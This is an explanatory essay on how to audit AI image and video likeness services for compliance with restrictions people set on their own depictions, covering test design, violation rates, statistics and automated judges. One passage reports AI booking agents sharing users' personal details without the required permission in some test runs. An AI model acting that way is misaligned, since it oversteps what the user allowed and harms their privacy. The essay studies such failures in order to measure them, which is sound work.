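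The calculation also needs a believable p, which not every model provides. In the phone study, GPT-4o's confidence in a decision tended to be higher when more people had made the same decision (a correlation of 0.51). GPT-4.1's confidence had no correlation with how many people had made the same decision.

Strict thresholds can also make a system look better than it is. With one setting, GPT-4o still decided 64 percent of requests by itself and never allowed anything the person had denied. But practically all of these decisions must have been refusals, because the model had initially denied about 64 percent of all requests, as calculated from the published error rates. The person had said yes to 30 percent of the requests that GPT-4o decided by itself.

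Models don't reliably ask only when necessary. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models as booking agents for a user who wanted to be asked before they shared either of two personal details. In 22 percent of the test runs, the agent shared such a detail without asking. The models that did best overall also asked fewer unnecessary questions, so an operator may not have to choose between protecting Ana and sparing her needless interruptions. However, the instructions in this test stated exactly when to ask, whereas a model in a likeness service would first have to recognize that a case was unclear.

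Asking Ana also reveals Ben's idea to her before he has decided to share it, so the service should tell him before it sends the question. If the video shows someone without an account, whose photo Ben uploaded, the service may have nobody to ask. It then has to refuse or allow the video itself, and it can't notify the person either.

A useful variation is to make the video but keep it as a private draft, which Ben can watch but not download or share until Ana answers. A mistake then does her much less harm, because at most one colleague has seen the video. If she doesn't reply within a day or so, the draft should expire rather than become public, since her silence may only mean she hasn't looked at her phone. When she does reply, the service can add her answer to her examples so it doesn't have to ask her about the mayor's cooking again.

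## How compliance could be measured at scale

Ana can check whether one video follows her rules by watching it. To measure how often a service follows everyone's rules, a laboratory or outside auditor would need many people, many requests and a way to judge thousands of outputs.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

Perhaps no public benchmark yet combines a particular person's likeness, rules set by someone other than the requester, and repeated edits. Several cover some of these features. Zhang and colleagues check each instruction separately and allow up to 12 ranks of authority, but their tasks involve only text and code. Elfatairy and colleagues left people out of their image prompts. In the benchmarks where a rule applies to a whole editing session, the requester sets the rule.

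*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, covers likenesses. Its policy forbids using someone's name or image to sell goods without consent, and allows uses the person has licensed. But the same policy applies to everyone, so a model could pass without reading anything Ana wrote.

Companies' own tests have a similar gap. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) has no category for restrictions that people set themselves. It puts compromising depictions of real people in an "Other" category, along with religious satire and attempts to bypass the safeguards. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models tested, 1.64 percent of the prompts in that category produced a harmful image that the filters missed. The card also doesn't report how often the system refused harmless requests.

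### Matched requests

A better test would start by sampling each type of restriction on Ana's list: forbidden topics, forbidden objects, required attributes and conditional permissions. The people who set them could be consenting volunteers or synthetic people. *VETO* (2026), a study of protecting images from AI editing, used only synthetic people, partly because its defamation tests needed realistic faces that belonged to nobody.

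Synthetic people work well for testing restrictions on objects and attributes, since any viewer can check whether a woman is wearing glasses. Restrictions on topics need real volunteers, because a synthetic person has no opinion on whether a joke about the mayor's cooking is political.

Two reviewers for *VETO* discarded every editing request that either of them found ambiguous. In a test of personal restrictions, the same rule would overstate the service's compliance, because many of its failures will be in unclear cases. The auditor should discard only impossible requests, such as changing the colour of a hat in a picture that has no hat.

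Each rule then needs four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | For "never show me holding alcohol" | For "no political commentary" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Ana waters her plants | Ana explains the subjunctive |
| Makes a violation likely | Ana hosts a rooftop party | Ana does stand-up on election night |
| Contradicts the rule | Ana toasts with champagne | Ana endorses a candidate |
| Allowed, but close to the border | Ana drinks coffee in a wine bar | Ana registers her address at the town hall |

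The auditor runs every request with Ana's rule, with no rule, and with an irrelevant rule such as "never show me with a dog". The runs without a rule give the baseline rate. The irrelevant rule shows whether a change comes from what Ana wrote or from having any rule at all, which might make a model more cautious in general.

Everything else should stay the same, including the random noise the model starts from. Many models let the auditor fix that noise with a number called a seed. Gautam and colleagues used the same seed for both prompts in a pair where they could, but they could not set it for GPT-Image-1.5 or Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image. Without a shared seed, the auditor can still compare averages but needs more outputs, because the pictures in a pair then also differ by chance.

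The laboratory should enter the rules through the service's own settings, so that the test also covers storing and retrieving them. If the service fails the test, the laboratory can repeat it with the rule typed directly into the prompt. A much better result would suggest that the rule was not reaching the model.

After the first output, the auditor applies the same sequence of edits under all three conditions and judges every version. Some edits should be harmless, such as softening the light, and others risky, such as "make it more festive". The results should separate new violations from those carried over from an earlier version, because otherwise one champagne glass in the first version could count as six failures.

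The auditor should also keep some of the rules and requests secret. An operator that has seen the whole test could tune its service to pass it, perhaps without getting much better at following rules outside the test.

### Violation rate, baseline and suppression

The main measures are simple fractions:

violation rate v = outputs that break the rule / outputs made with the rule in force
baseline rate b = outputs that would have broken it / outputs made without it
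suppression = 1 − v/b

Suppression is the share of expected violations that the rule prevented. (Rana used the same word for a difference between two probabilities.) These are invented results for Ana's alcohol rule, with 1,000 outputs behind each percentage:

| Request | No rule (b) | Rule about dogs | Rule about alcohol (v) | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
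| Violation likely | 60% | 58% | 6% | 90% |
| Contradicts the rule | 95% | 95% | 19% | 80% |
| Allowed, close to the border | 10% | 10% | 2% | 80% |

The neutral requests have the lowest suppression and the fewest violations. Their 20 percent suppression comes from a difference of one video, four instead of five, so it means almost nothing. If the baseline had been zero, suppression would have been undefined, because there would have been no violations to prevent. Suppression can also be negative if naming alcohol makes alcohol appear in the video.

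High suppression can be just as misleading. Preventing 90 percent of violations at parties is an achievement, but about one party video in 17 still shows Ana with a drink. She would care about that rate, v, while suppression is more useful to the engineers, who want to know whether the rule has any effect.

The average violation rate across all four kinds of request depends heavily on the mix. In this example, it is about 7 percent with equal numbers of each. It is about 1 percent if 90 percent of real requests are neutral, 8 percent make a violation likely, 1.5 percent are close to the border and 0.5 percent contradict the rule. OpenAI similarly notes that the prompts in its image tests were designed to produce violations and don't reflect ordinary use.

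A refused request has no output, so the violation rate depends on whether the auditor divides by outputs or by requests. Suppose a service receives 100 requests that contradict the rule, refuses 80, and makes 20 videos, of which 10 break the rule. The violation rate is then 50 percent of outputs but 10 percent of requests. The auditor should report both rates and the number of refusals.

Over-blocking is the share of allowed requests that the service refuses or alters. Moving Ana's coffee from the wine bar to a library counts as altering, so a judge has to compare the output with the request. The matched conditions also help measure how much over-blocking a rule adds. If the service refuses 2 percent of the allowed requests with no rule, 7 percent with the rule about dogs and 12 percent with the rule about alcohol, then the alcohol rule added 10 points, 5 of which also appeared with the dog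 rule, which had nothing to do with the request.

### What a small rate means for one person

A violation rate of 1 percent sounds low, but Ana's colleagues may make a lot of videos. If each output breaks her rule with probability v, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in n outputs is:

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

If each output independently has a 1 percent chance of violating a restriction (v = 0.01), the chance of at least one violation in 100 outputs (n = 100) is 63 percent. At 0.1 percent per output, that chance would be 9.5 percent. Reducing it to 5 percent would require a rate of about one violation in 2,000 outputs.

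Violations may be concentrated among a few people. If Ben alone keeps asking for rooftop parties with Ana in them, she could appear in several videos that break her restrictions while most other people have no violations. An average of 1 percent could mean that everyone has a 1 percent rate, or that one person in 20 has a 20 percent rate and the rest have no violations. The auditor should therefore report how much the rate varies between people, and the share of people with at least one violation.

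Some of that spread will be luck. If the true violation rate were 1 percent for everyone and the auditor checked 50 outputs per person, about 9 percent of people would still have two or more violations, which is an apparent rate of at least 4 percent. To find out whether the service really handles these people's rules worse, the auditor has to test those rules again with new outputs.

A rate per output also counts a private draft the same as a video with a million views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest instead measures prevalence, the share of all views that went to content breaking a given policy. A likeness service could report both measures, since prevalence better reflects the damage, but Ana may well object to a video that only Ben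 has watched.

### How many outputs are enough

Suppose an auditor finds no violations in 300 independent outputs. The true rate could still be about 1 percent, because a service with that rate would produce 300 clean outputs in a row about 5 percent of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a model produces n outputs with no violations, its violation rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 outputs with no violations.

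This again assumes independence, and outputs of the same person are not independent. They share a face and a set of rules, and if the service misreads one of those rules, it will probably misread it repeatedly. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if outputs of one person are no more alike than outputs of different people. With m outputs per person, the effective number of outputs is:

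effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 200 people with 50 outputs each and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so 10,000 outputs give as much information as about 1,700 independent ones. If none of the 10,000 broke a rule, the auditor could rule out violation rates above roughly 0.18 percent, compared with 0.03 percent if all the outputs were independent. Spreading the same 10,000 outputs over 1,000 people would make them equivalent to about 5,300 independent ones. Recruiting more volunteers is therefore usually a better use of money than making more videos of existing ones.

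Comparing two services, or two versions of the same service, takes still more data. In OpenAI's image tests, the share of prompts that led to an undetected harmful image fell by a third, from 1.64 percent with the previous system to 1.09 percent with the new one, but the drop wasn't statistically significant.

### How well judges agree with people

Nobody can watch every video in a test of this size, so a program has to judge most of them. Before relying on the program, the auditor has to compare its verdicts with human ones.

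Elfatairy and colleagues used human annotators for *NegT2IBench*, their benchmark of requests such as "a non-red cup". Three annotators from a pool of 36 looked at each of 600 images and answered a yes-or-no question about every object and every statement in the prompt. An image counted as correct if the majority accepted every part of it.

The benchmark's own judge is a chain of specialised programs that detect objects, outline them, classify colours and materials, and estimate depth. It gave the same verdict as the annotators on 523 of the 600 images, or 87.2 percent. That overstates its skill, because two judges who answered at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

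κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators accepted 34.3 percent of the images and the programs accepted 36.8 percent. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 12.6 percent and both reject 41.5 percent, for a chance agreement of 54.1 percent. The observed agreement was 87.2 percent, so kappa is (87.2 − 54.1) / (100 − 54.1), or 0.72. Elfatairy and colleagues report this as 72.0, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

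Qwen3-VL-32B scored 74.3, the highest of eight vision-language judges. A single annotator scored 65.6 against the majority of the other two, but this doesn't show that the programs are better than people, because a majority of two is a less reliable standard than a majority of three. The chain's score may also be slightly too high, because Elfatairy and colleagues tuned some of its thresholds on 140 of the same 600 images.

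The judges did best when the question left out the negation. For "a non-wooden bench", this meant asking whether the bench was wooden, with "no" as the right answer. When asked instead whether the bench was non-wooden, they lost 1.3 to 18.8 points of kappa. A judge that understands the negation should reverse its answer when the question is reversed, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so for only 77.5 percent of the negated statements. To check Ana's rule, the auditor should ask "Is Ana holding alcohol?" and have ordinary software record a "yes" as a violation.

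The auditor should also ask about one rule at a time. When Qwen3-VL-32B judged whether an image matched the whole prompt, its kappa fell from 74.3 to 48.2.

Even with good questions, negated statements were harder to judge. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly judged 81 percent of the negated statements that the image satisfied and 80 percent of those it violated. People found them harder too. All three annotators agreed on 70 percent of negated statements, compared with 88 percent of positive ones. Many of the statements were about distance or depth, though, and it is probably easier to see whether somebody has a beer in her hand.

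An automated judge can seem reasonable and still agree poorly with human labels. The labels that Gautam and colleagues' software gave its results, such as "always present", agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.09. Much of the disagreement came from a hand-set threshold that was too strict for "always present". Setting thresholds on one batch of human labels and checking them on another would probably have exposed the problem early.

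A judge that gets one video frame every two seconds will also miss about half of the champagne glasses that appear for one second.

### Letting the affected person decide

The judgments of three strangers are a good enough reference for a rule about an object, but for a rule such as "no political commentary", the reference should be the judgment of the volunteer who wrote it.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) introduces a benchmark for judges that apply different written policies to images, which is close to what measuring compliance at scale requires. Its policies come with examples of safe and unsafe images. The most permissive policy allows a political cartoon that insults a public figure, but a stricter one could forbid the same cartoon. A test with volunteers would go further, because each volunteer would supply a policy and have the final say on what it means.

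The volunteers should give their verdict on each output without knowing whether the rule was in force for it, and before seeing the judge's explanation. They should also judge some outputs twice, a few weeks apart. If Ana contradicts herself on one in five borderline videos, no judge can be expected to agree with her on much more than four in five of them. Volunteers must be free to skip outputs, since the test will produce some videos they have said they never want to see.

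When volunteers answer "unclear" for some outputs, the auditor can report the violation rate as a range. If 40 of 2,000 outputs are violations and another 60 are unclear, the rate is between 2 and 5 percent. A wide range suggests that the rules need restating, and a better model may not narrow it.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Most outputs comply, so even a good judge will mostly raise false alarms. Two figures describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of compliant outputs that it passes. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.90, the specificity is 0.98, and 1 percent of outputs really break a rule. In 10,000 outputs, the judge then handles the two groups like this:

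| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Break a rule | 100 | 90 |
| Comply | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 288 |

The judge flags 2.88 percent of outputs, nearly three times the true rate, and only 31 percent of its flags are correct. If the judge were as accurate as Qwen3-VL-32B was on negated statements, it would flag about 20 percent of outputs, and 4 percent of those flags would be correct.

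Kappa hides this problem because its value depends on how common violations are. The judge in the table would have a kappa of 88 on a validation set where half the outputs broke a rule, but only 46 on these 10,000 outputs. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore more useful to report.

They also make it possible to recover the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978. If f is the share of outputs that the judge flags, then:

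v = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.01, the 1 percent that the example started with.

In practice the auditor has to estimate both error rates from outputs that people have also judged, and at low violation rates the result is very sensitive to the specificity. If people check 1,000 compliant outputs, the judge should wrongly flag about 20 of them, but by chance it could easily be 12 or 28. The formula would then give a violation rate of 1.9 percent or 0.1 percent. The full expression for the uncertainty, adapted from Lee and colleagues, is:

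variance of v = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − v)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + v² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of outputs judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of compliant and violating outputs that people have labelled. With n = 10,000, m₀ = 1,000 and m₁ = 100, the 95 percent range is 1 percent plus or minus about 1 percentage point, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small batch of each kind first, then using the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most, which here means on compliant outputs.

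It would be more efficient for people to check all 288 flags and a random 1,000 of the outputs that the judge passed. The flags contain 90 confirmed violations. If the 1,000 passed outputs contain none, the 3/n approximation gives an upper limit of about 29 missed violations among all the outputs the judge passed, so between 0.9 and 1.2 percent of the 10,000 outputs broke a rule. This takes 1,288 human labels, slightly more than the 1,100 behind the formula's much wider range.

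The correction can also go wrong when the auditor compares services. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied how a judge's quality varies, using Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). On biology questions, one judge had an index of 0.18 when grading one model and 0.53 when grading another. When equal error rates were assumed, the comparison on those questions ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

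The same thing could happen between runs of one service with and without a rule. Ana may hold an obvious bottle of champagne when there is no rule, while the violations that remain under the rule may be ambiguous glasses, which the judge misses more often. That would exaggerate the suppression, so people need to label some outputs from each condition. The auditor should also correct v and b for the judge's errors before dividing them. If the true values are 1 and 60 percent, the judge's raw flags give a suppression of 95 percent instead of 98.

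### Auditing live outputs

A controlled test shows what a service can do with requests the auditor chose. Only the operator can measure what happens with real requests, and Pinterest's system is a good example to follow. Each day it draws a random sample that favors popular and suspicious items. A language model labels the sample, and people check some of the labels. The calculation then gives less weight to items that were more likely to be picked.

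A simpler version, stratified sampling, shows why the last step matters. Suppose that last month a service made a million videos of people who had rules in force, and its filters rated 10,000 as risky. Human reviewers label 1,000 of the risky videos and 1,000 of the rest.

| Group | Videos | Violations in 1,000 labelled | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Other | 990,000 | 2 | 1,980 |

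The estimated total is 3,980 violations, or 0.4 percent. Dividing the 202 violations found by the 2,000 labels would instead give 10 percent. Nearly half of the estimated violations are among videos that the filters did not flag, and the estimate for that group depends on two videos. The operator should therefore label more of these videos.

Sampling by risk saves a lot of work. At Pinterest, it raised the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11 times, according to Dobi and colleagues. In their simulation, moderate use of the risk score made the estimate almost twice as precise, but extreme use made it less precise than not using the score at all. They also found that the prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to judge Sora by the complaints that reached journalists.

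Pinterest has experts write and test a long prompt for each policy, but nobody will do that for each rule Ana sets on a likeness service. The service's operator could instead group similar rules, such as all bans on alcohol, and estimate the judge's error rates for each group.

Measuring over-blocking requires a separate sample. Meta reviews a sample of the content it acted against on Facebook and Instagram to estimate what share broke the rules, and reports the estimate with a 95 percent range. To calculate the over-blocking rate, an operator also needs to know how many requests the restrictions allowed. If 300 of 1,000 blocks were mistakes, 30 percent of the blocks were wrong, but only 0.3 percent of 100,000 allowed requests were blocked. If the service blocked Ben's request before making a video, the reviewer can judge only his prompt.

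### What an audit of live outputs would miss

A human reviewer needs to see Ana's rule, Ben's request and the video, all of which may be private. Even the rule alone can reveal a lot, since people who forbid alcohol may have a reason they haven't told their colleagues. Pinterest's labellers see content without user identities, but a video of Ana can't be anonymous if a reviewer has to check it against her rules. The operator could keep the reviews inside its own systems, limit them to a small sample and ask users for consent in advance. An outside auditor could check the procedure and receive only the totals.

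Videos also leave the service. OpenAI put standard signed metadata in all Sora videos and kept internal search tools that could trace a video or its sound back to the app. These tools help once somebody has found a suspicious video, but they don't find the copies that Ben sent to his friends. If the champagne appeared when someone edited the video in another company's app, it isn't clear which company's violation rate should include it.

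The most serious gap is that the sample misses people whom the service doesn't recognise. If Ben uploads a holiday photo of Ana and the service fails to recognise her, it applies none of her rules and records no rule in force, so the video never enters the sample. *ReVision* (2026), which describes a system for replacing unacceptable content in generated images, used a detector that compares faces with those of known celebrities to measure whether famous people remained recognisable. Ana, a Spanish teacher, isn't in such a database. The operator could compare every upload with its stored likenesses, but that would mean scanning the faces of many people who never signed up.

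Suppose the service recognises people in 90 percent of relevant requests and breaks their rules in 1 percent of those. In the other 10 percent it applies no rules and breaks them at the baseline rate of 60 percent. The true violation rate is then 6.9 percent, but an audit of the service's own records would show 1 percent. An auditor could estimate the missed violations by having friends of consenting volunteers upload ordinary photographs of the volunteers, and counting how often the service applies the right rules.
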